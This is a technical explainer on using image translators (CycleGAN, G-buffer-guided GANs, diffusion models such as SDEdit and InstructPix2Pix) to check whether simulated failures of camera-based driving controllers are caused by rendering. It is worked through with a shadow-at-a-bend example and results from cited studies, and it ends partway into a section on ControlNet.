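# Translating simulator images into realistic ones, and back, when testing camera-based controllers for failures

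## Why translate a simulated failure into realistic images?

In the testing of self-driving software, image translation means changing a camera frame's visual style while keeping the scene the same. A learned model, the translator, either makes a frame from a driving simulator look as if a real camera took it (sim-to-real translation) or converts a real frame to the simulator's style (real-to-sim translation). Engineers use translation when a simulated car has failed a test and they want to know whether the failure depends on the simulator's graphics.

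The software under test is a camera-based controller, a learned system that turns camera images into driving commands. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, describe two designs. In one, a neural network labels what is in the image, and ordinary software uses the labels to decide how to steer. In the other, the end-to-end design, a single network computes the steering angle directly from the image. Both work in a loop in which the camera delivers a frame, the controller issues a command, the vehicle moves, and the next frame shows a slightly different view. In a simulator, a rendering engine renders the frames and a physics model computes the motion.

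A run counts as a failure only if the car breaks a stated safety requirement. For lane keeping, this requirement is usually a distance. Ul Haq and colleagues, for example, treat the car as having left its lane once it is 1.5 m or more from the lane's centre. The verdict of a run is whether the car met the requirement, and a simulated counterexample is a simulated run in which it did not.

Engineers mostly look for counterexamples in simulation because road testing is slow and dangerous. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show statistically that a system matches human drivers on fatalities, and that the failures testers hope to find would endanger other people. A simulator can run dangerous scenes in parallel and repeat them, and a search algorithm can look for scenes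 that are likely to cause failures. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), each test is a road scored by the car's largest distance from the centre line, and the algorithm recombines and mutates the more promising roads to make new ones. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) instead start from near misses and try small variations of each. They report finding 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor did.

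### A shadow at a bend

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that estimates a taxiing plane's position from a wing camera and steers it along the runway centreline. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Because the researchers often started it further away, they gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 m and required it to stay there. In about 4,000 runs in the flight simulator X-Plane, TaxiNet met this requirement 55.2% of the time, and the plane left the runway in 9.1% of runs. One group of failures was puzzling because it occurred on bright, clear afternoons. The researchers noticed that the plane's shadow was moving across the image at those times. When they switched off shadow rendering, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

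Suppose a search finds a simulated run in which a lane-keeping network drives a car well except at one left-hand bend, where the car leaves the road whenever a shadow crosses the lane line, but not otherwise.

This failure has two possible explanations. The network may have learned to take a strong dark edge for a lane marking, in which case a tree's shadow on a real bend could send a real car off the road. Or it may be reacting to the rendering, because the simulator draws the shadow with a harder edge than sunlight would, on asphalt with no grain. In that case, the network would cope with a photograph of the same place. Switching the shadow off does not show which explanation is right, since the runs with and without it both take place in the simulator. Fremont and colleagues point out that their failure cases could easily arise in the real world, and this is plainly true of the scene,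 because planes do cast shadows. It does not establish whether the network would respond to a camera image of the shadow as it did to X-Plane's. The same question arises whenever a failure depends on appearance. In *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents the search toolkit behind the TaxiNet tests, the counterexample is a crash in which a network misses traffic cones because the car behind them is orange.

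### Why engineers doubt the simulator

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways it can make a test result wrong. A false alarm is a failure in simulation that would not occur in reality. A false alarm at the bend would waste engineering time, perhaps on retraining the controller against shadows that no real road has, or lead engineers to reject a sound controller. False confidence is a passed test where the real system would fail. If the simulator drew its shadows so faintly that the car always got round the bend, the car would go on the road with the defect. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest stricter acceptance criteria where false confidence is the more serious error, and want testers to report the extra false alarms that result.

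There is good evidence that whether a controller fails a test can depend on the simulator as well as the controller. Sorokin and colleagues tested one lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road, with three curves, in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in Udacity but drifted out in Donkey and BeamNG. When they searched with a single simulator, on average only 47% of the failures they found also appeared in the others. Searching with several simulators at once raised the share to 70%. These results don't show that graphics caused the differences, because the simulators also differ in their physics, and the researchers list unstable timing and bugs among the possible causes. Lambertenghi and colleagues also note that a real car may behave differently even when simulators agree.

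A comparison by Ul Haq and colleagues bears more directly on the graphics. They matched 92 simulated image sequences with stretches of real dashboard video that called for similar steering, then compared three networks' steering errors on the two. For the networks Autumn and Komanda, the average errors on simulated and real images were within 2.5° of each other in over 95% of the pairs. For a third network, Chauffeur, this held in only 66.3% of the pairs, and in all the others the error was larger on the simulated images. The researchers suspect that Chauffeur had overfitted to the texture of real photographs. They still judged simulated images a reliable substitute overall, which seems fair for averages. But if the car at the bend runs on a network like Chauffeur, there is serious reason to suspect that its single simulated failure is a false alarm.

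### One bad frame is not a failed run

One way to test the failure is to translate the worst frame from the bend into a realistic image, give it to the network and check the steering angle. This is a single-frame test, which compares the controller's output on a fixed image with the output it should give. The result can differ considerably from that of a closed-loop run, where the controller's commands move the vehicle and so determine the next frame.

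Suppose the shadow makes the network steer 2.5° too far to the right on one frame. Ul Haq and colleagues calculate that an error of this size takes a car travelling at 30 km/h about a metre off the lane centre if it lasts 2.7 seconds, or 54 frames at the 20 frames per second of their real video. If the error lasts only one frame, it shifts the car by less than two centimetres. The next frame shows the car slightly off its line, and a working network will steer back.

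The errors matter if they accumulate. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a range of driving networks in the simulator CARLA and found that their prediction error on recorded images was only weakly related to how well they drove. They argue that errors scattered to both sides make the car weave a little around its path, whereas a steady bias to one side leads to a crash. An experiment in *MoDitector* (2025) fits this explanation. The researchers added random noise to the outputs of separate modules in a driving system, and the noise did not reliably make the whole system fail unless it was extreme.

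Small errors can also do more harm than their size suggests. In one scenario from Ul Haq and colleagues, the network's error stayed below 1° on every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre. Across 90 scenarios, their recorded-image tests and closed-loop tests disagreed in 45.5% of cases for Autumn, 60% for Komanda and 63.3% for Chauffeur. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed on recorded images and failed in the closed-loop test. A single bad frame can still be harmless, because their recorded-image score averages the error over a whole sequence, and one bad frame hardly changes that average. A shadow across the lane line is worrying because it stays in view for many frames as the car approaches, long enough to push the steering the same way each time.

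### Where to put the translator

An engineer who suspects the rendering can put a translator in three different places, and each answers a different question about the bend.

The least demanding method is translated replay, in which the engineer saves the frames of the failed run, translates them, and feeds them to the controller without letting its commands change the run. This tests whether the controller would have given the same commands if the same views had looked like photographs. Since nothing has to happen in real time, the translator can be slow, and the engineer can compare the steering angles for the original and translated frames one by one. But once the controller steers differently on a translated frame, the car would have been somewhere else by the next one, so the recorded frames no longer show what its camera would see. Replay can therefore show whether the controller reacts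 differently to the shadow, but not whether the car would still fail at the bend.

Translated recordings can also be used for measurement. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) studied how far failures in a simulator carry over to a small physical car, which had no instrument to measure its position across the track. They used CycleGAN, a translator that needs no matching pairs of images, to make simulator frames look real. They then trained a second network on these frames, labelled with the positions the simulator had recorded, to estimate the car's position from its own camera.

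To check whether a simulated failure also happens with realistic images, engineers have to run the translator between the simulator and the controller during the test. The simulator renders a frame, the translator makes it look realistic, the controller steers using the translated frame, and the simulated car moves accordingly. If the car left the road at a bend in the original simulation, engineers can then see whether it still does. They are looking for failure preservation, which means that the controller fails after translation as it did before, and for the same reason.

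The remaining place is behind a real camera. A real car drives a real bend, and the translator turns each camera frame into simulator style before the controller receives it. The engineer is now asking whether the failure persists when everything except the look of the images is real. If the car runs wide just as the simulated one did, the simulator's physics was not to blame. The controller has still not dealt with an ordinary photograph of the shadow, though, so the doubt about rendering stands. (Lambertenghi and colleagues use the word "real2sim" more broadly, for any use of real-world information to build or calibrate a simulation, such as reconstructing a crash from its records.)

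### What translation leaves alone

How much a realistic image is worth depends on what the test is for. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries about how they test automated driving. The practitioners judged a simulator's fidelity by its purpose, since one that is good enough for testing planning or control may be unfit for testing perception. Two of them named lighting and shadows among the effects that are costly or difficult to reproduce faithfully, so the failure at the bend falls in the area where they trust simulators least. Some mentioned newer rendering methods, such as 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene from photographs, but said that materials and reflections remain hard. The sample is small, and seven of the nine came through the researchers' own contacts. The researchers also relied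 on what people told them and did not watch any testing. The interviews show how some experienced engineers think about fidelity, but not how common those views are.

One of the nine said that simulation in software may be enough for some functions but cannot expose hardware failures or delays. Another had found that a network may behave differently once engineers have converted and compressed it for the car's own computer. Translation solves neither problem, because it changes only the images that reach the controller. If the simulated tyres grip too little, the car will run wide at the bend with both rendered and translated images. If a real steering motor responds a tenth of a second later than the simulated one, the translated run will not include that delay. An oncoming van programmed never to give way will behave the same way after translation.

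Lambertenghi and colleagues, who surveyed 235 studies of the reality gap, argue that a better image may not change the controller's behaviour, while a small timing error may change the test's verdict when a car is close to its braking limit. They want researchers to trace each discrepancy from the image to the controller's behaviour and then to the verdict, with evidence for both steps. They could not tell from the data they had extracted how many of the studies had done this.

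## How does CycleGAN learn to translate without matching image pairs?

The most direct way to train a translator is to give it simulator frames paired with photographs of the same scenes. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) presented pix2pix, a translator that learns from matching pairs like these. Such pairs hardly exist for driving. To pair a single frame of the bend, an engineer would need a real road with the same curve, a camera at the same point in the lane and a tree casting the same shadow, and would then have to repeat this for thousands of other frames.

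CycleGAN, which Stocco and colleagues used for their small car, does not need matching image pairs. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) trained it on two separate image collections in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. For the bend, one collection would hold simulator frames and the other dashboard photographs taken on any roads. Learning from such collections is called unpaired translation.

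### A generator and a discriminator

Both methods train neural networks against each other, an arrangement called a generative adversarial network (GAN). One network, the generator, takes an image and produces a new one. The other, the discriminator, scores how likely an image is to be a real photograph. The discriminator learns to score photographs high and generated images low, while the generator learns to produce images that score high.

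The advantage is that nobody has to write down what makes a picture look real. *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* (Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun, 2021) gives the example of sensor noise. If photographs contain noise and rendered frames do not, the discriminator soon relies on it to tell them apart, and the generator's score improves when it adds noise.

Call the collection of simulator frames X and the collection of photographs Y. A generator G turns a frame x into a photograph-like image G(x), and a discriminator D_Y scores images between 0 and 1. The adversarial loss is

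$$\mathcal{L}_{GAN}(G, D_Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D_Y(G(x)))]$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over a collection and y is a photograph from Y. The first term is highest when D_Y gives every photograph a 1, the second when it gives every translated frame a 0. Training adjusts D_Y to raise the sum and G to lower it.

The discriminator in CycleGAN scores overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels rather than the whole frame. Isola and colleagues, who use the same design in pix2pix, describe it as a kind of texture or style loss. A patch can show whether asphalt has grain and how sharp a shadow's edge is, but it may not show whether the road still bends left after translation.

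A larger weakness is that the loss compares collections of images, not individual ones. A generator could turn the frame of the bend into a convincing photograph of a straight road without penalty, provided its outputs as a whole looked like the photographs in Y. Infinitely many mappings would satisfy the loss equally well, as Zhu and colleagues point out. They also found that training on this loss alone often ends in mode collapse, where every input produces the same output.

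### What pairs add

pix2pix ties the output to the input in two ways. Its discriminator receives the input along with the output, so a good picture of the wrong road counts as a fake. A second term, the L1 loss, adds up the absolute differences between the pixels of the output and those of the matching photograph. On its own, the L1 loss gives blurry pictures, because the safest guess among several plausible images is their average.

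Isola and colleagues measured the effect on Cityscapes, a collection of German street photographs in which annotators have labelled what each pixel shows. The generator turned these label maps into photographs, and a separate network tried to recover the labels from them. This network labelled 42% of pixels correctly when the generator was trained with the L1 loss alone, 57% with the adversarial loss alone, and 66% with both. On the real photographs, it labelled 80% correctly. When the researchers dropped the L1 loss and hid the input from the discriminator, accuracy fell to 22%, and the generator produced almost the same picture for every label map.

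An engineer can train pix2pix on Cityscapes, which pairs photographs with label maps, and then apply it to the label maps that a simulator can export for any frame. This avoids the need for matching simulator images and photographs. *CARLA2Real* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2024) describes an earlier study that tried this for a driving agent in the simulator CARLA and found almost no improvement over the raw frames. For the bend, a more basic problem is that a label map marks the road but not the shadow lying on it. The translator has to make up the lighting, so the shadow being tested is lost before translation begins.

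### There and back again

CycleGAN replaces the missing pairs with a return trip. Zhu and colleagues compare it to translating a sentence from English into French and back, which should give the original sentence. They train a second generator, F, that turns photographs into simulator-style images, along with a second discriminator, D_X, that scores how much an image looks like a simulator frame. The cycle-consistency loss penalises whatever the round trip changes:

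$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1] + \mathbb{E}_{y}[\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1]$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the same L1 difference that pix2pix uses, but CycleGAN compares each image with its own reconstruction, so it needs no matching photograph.

There is also an optional identity loss. It gives each generator an image that is already in the target style and penalises any change:

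$$\mathcal{L}_{identity}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\|G(y) - y\|_1] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\|F(x) - x\|_1]$$

Zhu and colleagues added the identity loss because CycleGAN often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets. The other losses allow this, since a sunset is a realistic photograph and F can learn to turn it back into day. A similar change of tint would alter the contrast between the shadow and the asphalt at the bend. The identity loss discourages such changes only indirectly, because it doesn't measure what G does to a simulator frame.

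Safayani, Mirzapour and colleagues (2025), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation with Content Preserving Perspective*, a review of the field, give the full objective as a sum of four losses, two of them weighted:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{GAN}(G, D_Y) + \mathcal{L}_{GAN}(F, D_X) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{cyc} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{identity}$$

Each direction of translation has its own adversarial loss. The weights λ and β scale the cycle and identity losses. Zhu and colleagues used λ = 10 throughout and set β to half of λ when they included the identity loss. Training adjusts G and F to minimize the total loss, and D_X and D_Y to maximize it.

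### The bend in one training step

Suppose the program picks the frame of the bend, x, and a random photograph of a village street, y. G translates x, and D_Y scores the result. Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable, so G's penalty is (D_Y(G(x)) − 1)². If D_Y scores the translated bend 0.3, the penalty is 0.49.

F then converts the translated bend back into simulator style, and the program compares the result with x. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the two images differ by 0.05 on average, the cycle loss adds 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. (Implementations usually average the L1 difference over pixels, as this example does.) The program does the same in reverse for the village street, converting the photograph into simulator style and back. It then adds up the penalties and slightly adjusts the weights of G and F to reduce the total.

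The program updates the discriminators separately. D_Y's update moves its score for the village photograph towards 1 and its scores for translated frames towards 0. The program takes those frames from a store of 50 earlier outputs, which keeps the networks from adjusting only to each other's latest change. Zhu and colleagues trained the networks for 200 passes through their data. After training, G does sim-to-real translation and F does real-to-sim.

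If G removes the shadow, F receives clean asphalt and cannot redraw the shadow unless G has left a faint hidden signal in the image. Without that signal, the reconstruction lacks the shadow and the cycle loss rises, but only slightly. If the shadow covers 1% of the frame and is 0.4 darker than the road, the average difference grows by 0.004 and the weighted loss by 0.04. An increase in D_Y's score from 0.30 to 0.33 would offset that. If most of the photographs come from overcast days, hard shadows make a frame look less like them, so removing the shadow could well raise the score by that much.

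An accurate round trip does not guarantee a correct translation either, since F can undo any swap that G makes consistently. When Zhu and colleagues trained CycleGAN to turn photographs into label maps, it sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. They suspected that some errors of this kind could be impossible to fix without at least a little labelled data.

The CycleGAN paper's tests of the separate losses are less clear-cut than its conclusion that both are critical. In translating photographs to labels, the full CycleGAN got 58% of pixels right. The adversarial loss alone got 53%, even though without the cycle loss the model had collapsed and gave the same label map for every photograph. Street scenes are apparently so alike that one fixed map is right for half the pixels. A stricter score, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over the classes, separates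 the two versions better, with 0.16 for the full CycleGAN and 0.07 for the adversarial loss alone. pix2pix, which trains on matched pairs, reached 0.32. From labels to photographs, however, the full method hardly beat the adversarial loss alone, with 52% of pixels right against 51%.

CycleGAN did well at changing colour and texture but had little success changing shape. When Zhu and colleagues tried to turn dogs into cats, it barely altered the picture. This limitation is mostly welcome when testing a lane-keeping network, because the road should keep its shape in translation.

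### Checking the output against the simulator's labels

A simulator's records contain more about a scene than the finished frame does. Bujwid, Azizpour and colleagues (2018), in *GANtruth*, use its labels to check the translated image. In the notation above, their extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{GT} = \sum_{x} \ell\big(f(G(x)),\, s_x\big)$$

Here s_x is the simulator's label for frame x, f is a network that estimates such labels from real photographs, and ℓ measures the difference between the two labels. If G moves the edge of the road at the bend, f will label some pixels as grass that the simulator labeled as asphalt, and the loss will go up. The researchers train f beforehand and then freeze it, because if f kept training alongside G, it could learn to ignore G's changes. They tried the loss with three kinds of label: the class of each pixel, its depth, and the outline of each object.

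GANtruth translated frames from SYNTHIA, a synthetic driving dataset, with Cityscapes as the target. Human raters preferred its results with class and depth labels to those of UNIT, an unpaired translator that, like CycleGAN, uses a cycle loss, 62% of the time. They preferred UNIT with the same two checks over plain UNIT 70% of the time.

In a second, less encouraging test, Bujwid and colleagues trained a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, on different sets of images and tested it on real photographs. Its overlap score was 24.9% after training on raw synthetic frames, 26.6% with GANtruth's translations, and 57.0% with real photographs. With UNIT's translations the score was 23.0%, lower than with no translation. The researchers warn that visually appealing images are not necessarily useful for training.

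The label loss constrains only what the labels describe. If the whole road surface is one class, the shadow and the painted line have no labels of their own, so G can fade both without penalty as long as f still classifies the area as road. GANtruth on its own also failed to keep the colours of the original frames, but combining it with UNIT fixed this.

### Feeding in the renderer's buffers

Richter and colleagues use the simulator's information earlier, as an input to the translator. Before a renderer finishes a frame, it commonly stores several image-sized layers of data called G-buffers. One holds the distance to each visible surface, another holds the direction the surface faces (its normal), and others hold its base colour, glossiness and further material properties. The researchers extracted these buffers from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, along with an approximate measure of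 the light falling on each surface.

An encoder network processes the buffers, with separate streams for different classes of object. At every location in the picture, the translator normalises its internal features, multiplies them by one learned number and adds another. Both numbers depend on the encoder's output, so the translator can treat glossy car paint differently from asphalt even where they have the same colour in the frame.

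This translator does not convert its output back into the original image. The LPIPS loss compares the input and output frames through the features of a pretrained network and penalises large differences in structure. A set of discriminators rewards realism, and they also receive a label map so that they can apply different criteria to road and trees. LPIPS still allows small changes, and the balance between preserving structure and realism depends on a weight that the researchers chose.

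They also explained a common artifact, meaning image content that the translator has added or distorted. Earlier translators from the game to Cityscapes often put trees in the sky and a star-shaped car badge at the bottom of the frame. The top of the picture usually shows sky in the game but often shows trees in Cityscapes, and the bonnet of the Cityscapes camera car carries a star. A discriminator can use either difference to detect a fake, so a generator scores better if it adds the trees and the star.

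Richter and colleagues reduced the problem by training on smaller patches, which covered about 7% of the image, compared with 30 to 50% in earlier work. They then used a pretrained network to match each game patch with photographic patches of similar content. This brings back a loose kind of pairing, between patches that only resemble each other.

The buffers make the images more realistic, but most of the improvement comes from the rest of the method. On one of the researchers' measures of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, the original game frames scored 56.9, while the method's output scored 6.3 without buffers and 3.6 with all of them. Because this is a measure of realism, it does not show how well the buffers keep a particular shadow or lane line in place.

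### CARLA2Real

Richter and colleagues' method took half a second per frame, too slow for most uses inside a running simulation. Pasios and Nikolaidis adapted it to CARLA and measured 1.35 seconds per frame with the original settings, even on a newer graphics card. They cut the generator down to a single layer, which reduced the time to 0.3 seconds per frame, and then reached 13 frames per second with optimised software and lower numerical precision.

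CARLA gives the translator less information than the game does. It has no dedicated lighting buffer, and the researchers left out its buffer for precomputed shadows because it was black in every town. The translator therefore has to learn about shadows mainly from the rendered frame. The translator also smooths the jagged edges that CARLA gives to shadows and objects. At the bend, an unnaturally hard shadow edge may be causing the failure. If the car stays on the road once that edge is softer, the rendering becomes the most likely cause, but the training doesn't check whether the shadow now looks as it would in sunlight.

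Pasios and Nikolaidis tested the translated frames by training segmentation networks on them. The table gives the average overlap between predicted and true regions for CARLA's most detailed town. A score of 1 would mean perfect overlap.

| Training images | Tested on CARLA frames | Tested on translated frames | Tested on Cityscapes photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA frames | 0.555 | 0.194 | 0.065 |
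| Translated frames | 0.252 | 0.544 | 0.167 |
| Cityscapes photographs | not tested | not tested | 0.414 |

Training on translated images more than doubled the network's average score on real photographs, but the score was still well under half that of a network trained on photographs. The gain was much larger for road surface, where the score rose from 0.125 to 0.700, than for traffic signs, where it rose from 0.008 to 0.033. The network trained on photographs scored 0.881 on road surface and 0.462 on traffic signs. A lane-keeping network depends mainly on the road, so the average probably understates how useful translated images are for it.

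The first row matters more for testing. When a network trained on CARLA frames was given translated versions of similar scenes, its score fell from 0.555 to 0.194. The controller at the bend could fail in the same way if it learned to drive in the simulator. It might leave the road because the style of the translated frames is new to it, whether or not there is a shadow.

### What engineers would use now

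CycleGAN dates from 2017, and researchers have since built many alternatives. Safayani and colleagues reviewed nearly 70 translation models and found that GANs were still the largest family, though this reflects what researchers have published more than what they would choose today. The review lists translating simulated images into real ones among the tasks that must fully preserve content, and several later GANs try to enforce this without translating the image back. CUT is trained so that each output patch matches the corresponding input patch more closely than it matches other patches. GcGAN relies on the fact that flipping or rotating a picture does not change what it shows, so translating a flipped frame should give the same result as flipping the translated frame.

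The review also covers diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then rebuild it step by step. Recent work on realistic rendering often combines them with the renderer's buffers, and *GeRM* (2026) cites RGB↔X and Nvidia's Cosmos as examples. *GeRM* also criticises methods that lack paired training data, including the one by Richter and colleagues, because they often do little more than adjust the picture's tones or produce unstable structure. However, *GeRM* proposes a competing method, with a new dataset built to supply the guidance they lack. CycleGAN is still used where speed matters, sometimes as a fast copy of a diffusion model.

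*RGBX-Next* (2026) creates its own pairs by using one model to estimate the buffers behind real videos. It then trains a video diffusion model to produce realistic frames from buffers. Each real frame is thus paired with a description of its scene, like the label maps that come with Cityscapes photographs, but more detailed and made without hand labelling. Once trained, the model also accepts buffers from a rendered 3D scene. Text prompts can make the result look more realistic or more synthetic while its geometry and colours still follow the buffers. Whether the result keeps the shadow at the bend depends largely on whether any of those buffers records it.

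## How do diffusion models translate a frame, and what keeps the scene in place?

CycleGAN learns only to translate between the two image collections it trains on, whereas a diffusion model learns the more general task of removing noise from pictures. After training on photographs, it can turn pure noise into a new photograph, and engineers can adapt the process to start from a simulator frame instead. The model fills in whatever the noise has hidden, so something else has to keep the road, the lane line and the shadow where they were.

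### Adding noise and removing it

Most diffusion models build on the method in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). Training begins by corrupting images in 1,000 small steps. At step t, the program multiplies the image by √(1 − β_t), which shrinks its pixel values slightly, and adds random noise with variance β_t. The variance rises evenly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last.

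The program can also jump straight to any step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives this by multiplying the shrinking factors together and combining the separate additions of noise into one.

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\; \varepsilon$$

Here x_0 is the original image, x_t is the noisy one, and ε is random noise with variance 1. The number ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t. It starts close to 1 and falls almost to 0, at which point only noise remains.

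A neural network, the denoiser, learns to undo the damage. The program picks a training image and a step at random, adds the corresponding noise, and gives the result to the denoiser along with the step number. The denoiser ε_θ estimates the noise, and training reduces its squared error:

$$\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$$

Nobody has to label the images or pair them with others. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards through the steps:

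$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Each step subtracts a small part of the estimated noise and rescales the image, and every step but the last then adds a little fresh noise z. Ho and colleagues observed that the large features of a picture appear first and the details last.

They also dropped the extra weight that the theory behind the method gives to images with very little noise, where only fine detail is missing. Without it, their model described real images slightly less precisely, but the pictures it generated looked far better. On a standard collection of small images, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images as a group differ from real ones, fell from 13.5 to 3.2.

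### Translation by partial noising

*SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) starts from an existing image, such as a simulator frame. It adds noise to the image up to a chosen step in the schedule, then runs the denoiser back from there. The noise strength is the fraction of the schedule used. At 0 the image comes back unchanged, and at 1 the output is a random photograph unrelated to the input.

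The noising formula gives how much of the frame survives. Suppose again that the shadow at the bend is 0.4 darker than the asphalt, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Ho and colleagues use a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles the difference to 0.8. Their noise schedule gives the following values.

| Noise strength | Image multiplied by | Noise multiplied by | Remaining shadow contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
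| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

At a strength of 0.1, the shadow's contrast is more than twice the typical noise on a single pixel, so its outline is easy to make out. At 0.5, the contrast is less than a quarter of the noise, but the denoiser can still detect a dark patch on the road because averaging over 2,500 pixels reduces the noise to about 0.02.

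A short piece of worn lane line inside the shadow is harder to preserve. If it covers 40 pixels and is 0.2 brighter than the shaded asphalt, its remaining contrast at a strength of 0.5 is 0.11, while the average noise over those pixels is 0.15. The denoiser therefore has to fill in the line largely from what roads usually look like. It may draw a crisp line through the shadow or leave a gap, and either could change how the controller steers.

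This is why realism and faithfulness conflict. The simulator's defects, such as asphalt without grain and overly hard shadow edges, are fine details too. Noise strong enough to remove them also removes other details of the same size, including any small disturbance that caused the failure.

Meng and colleagues measured the trade-off by turning rough paintings of bedrooms and churches into photographs. As the noise strength rose, the results looked more like real photographs and less like the paintings. Strengths between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well. A simulator frame already looks much more like a photograph than a six-colour painting does, so it probably needs less noise, and there is no reason to assume the same range suits driving.

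They also prove a limit on how far the output can move from the input, for a version of the method that adds noise without shrinking the image. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|x^{(g)} - \text{SDEdit}(x^{(g)}; t_0)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2(t_0)\left(C\sigma^2(t_0) + d + 2\sqrt{-d\log\delta} - 2\log\delta\right)$$

The left side is the sum of the squared changes over the whole picture. On the right, t_0 is the noise strength, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, d is the number of pixel values, and C is a bound on the size of the denoiser's output. More noise allows more change, but the bound limits only the total change across the picture. Erasing a shadow that covers 1% of the frame and is 0.4 darker than the road produces an average squared change of 0.01 × 0.4² = 0.0016 per pixel value. The term σ²d alone allows for that once σ passes 0.04, which is very little noise. The denoiser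 may well keep the shadow at that level, but the proof does not guarantee it.

To choose the strength, Meng and colleagues suggest trying a value on one image, deciding whether the result should be more faithful or more realistic, and halving the range of values each time. They then use the same value for every image in the task. In their tests, human raters judged SDEdit's results more realistic than those of four GAN methods in 80 to 98% of comparisons. Those methods search for the closest picture that a trained generator can produce, so the result is only weak evidence about CycleGAN, which Meng and colleagues did not test.

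### Instructions in words

Many later models save computing time by running the diffusion steps on a compressed version of the image. An encoder first turns the image into a much smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder turns the grid back into pixels after the last step. Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this type, also takes a text description of the picture it should produce.

*InstructPix2Pix* (2022) adapts Stable Diffusion to edit an existing image according to a written instruction, such as "make this look like a dashboard photograph". Its training examples each consist of an image, an instruction and the edited image. Other AI models made these examples, according to *Focus on Your Instruction* (2023), a paper that tries to make such edits more precise. Training sometimes leaves out the image or the instruction, so the denoiser also learns to estimate the noise without them.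 When editing, the program combines three estimates:

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon(\varnothing, \varnothing) + s_I\,[\varepsilon(c_I, \varnothing) - \varepsilon(\varnothing, \varnothing)] + s_T\,[\varepsilon(c_I, c_T) - \varepsilon(c_I, \varnothing)]$$

Here c_I is the input image, c_T is the instruction, and ∅ marks an input that the program has left out. The first bracket is the difference the image makes to the estimate, and the second is the difference the instruction makes. The image guidance s_I and the text guidance s_T scale these two differences.

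More image guidance keeps more of the original detail but weakens the instruction's effect, while too much text guidance can change the picture more than the user wanted. The useful range can be narrow. *SynCDR* (2024), which used the model to turn photographs of birds into paintings, tried image guidance from 1 to 1.6 and settled on 1.2. At 1, an edit sometimes changed the picture so much that it no longer showed the same kind of bird. Even so, the model preserved the kind of bird better than Img2Img, a partial-noising method.

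Both settings apply to the whole frame at the bend. An engineer can ask for a sunny road with a tree's shadow on it, but a prompt cannot specify to within a few pixels where the shadow crosses the line. Raising the image guidance helps keep the shadow in place, but it also keeps more of the simulator's look.

### Keeping the road's own pixels

Inpainting redraws only part of an image, which gives the engineer direct control over where changes happen. The engineer supplies a mask that marks the pixels to keep. In Meng and colleagues' version, the program denoises the rest of the image as usual. After each step, it overwrites the protected pixels with the original ones, adding as much noise as the rest of the image still contains. By the last step no noise is left, so the protected area matches the original. Generating the surroundings alongside the original content helps the two parts fit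 together.

The researchers tried this on portraits onto which users had pasted new hair or glasses. They measured unwanted changes outside the edited area with LPIPS, the measure of visual difference that Richter and colleagues used as a loss. SDEdit scored 0.03, while the GAN methods scored 0.21 to 0.33.

A simulator can export an exact mask of the road, so protecting the road is easy. For the bend, however, this defeats the purpose of the test, because the mask preserves the simulator's asphalt and the hard edge of its shadow, which are the features in doubt. If the car still runs off the road after the program has redrawn the trees, sky and verge, the engineer has learned that the failure does not depend on the surroundings, but the controller still has not been tested on a realistic shadow. The new scenery may also not match the shadow, since nothing forces the program to put a tree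 where it would cast that shadow.

### Edges, depth and segmentation

A translator can also follow a map of the scene while redrawing every pixel. *AtteConDA* (Noguchi, 2026) describes ControlNet as freezing a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion and adding trainable branches that take in maps of edges, depth or object classes. The frozen part retains what it learned from its large training set, and the new branches steer it towards the right layout. Partial noising hides detail in the frame, whereas these maps stay free of noise through every denoising step.

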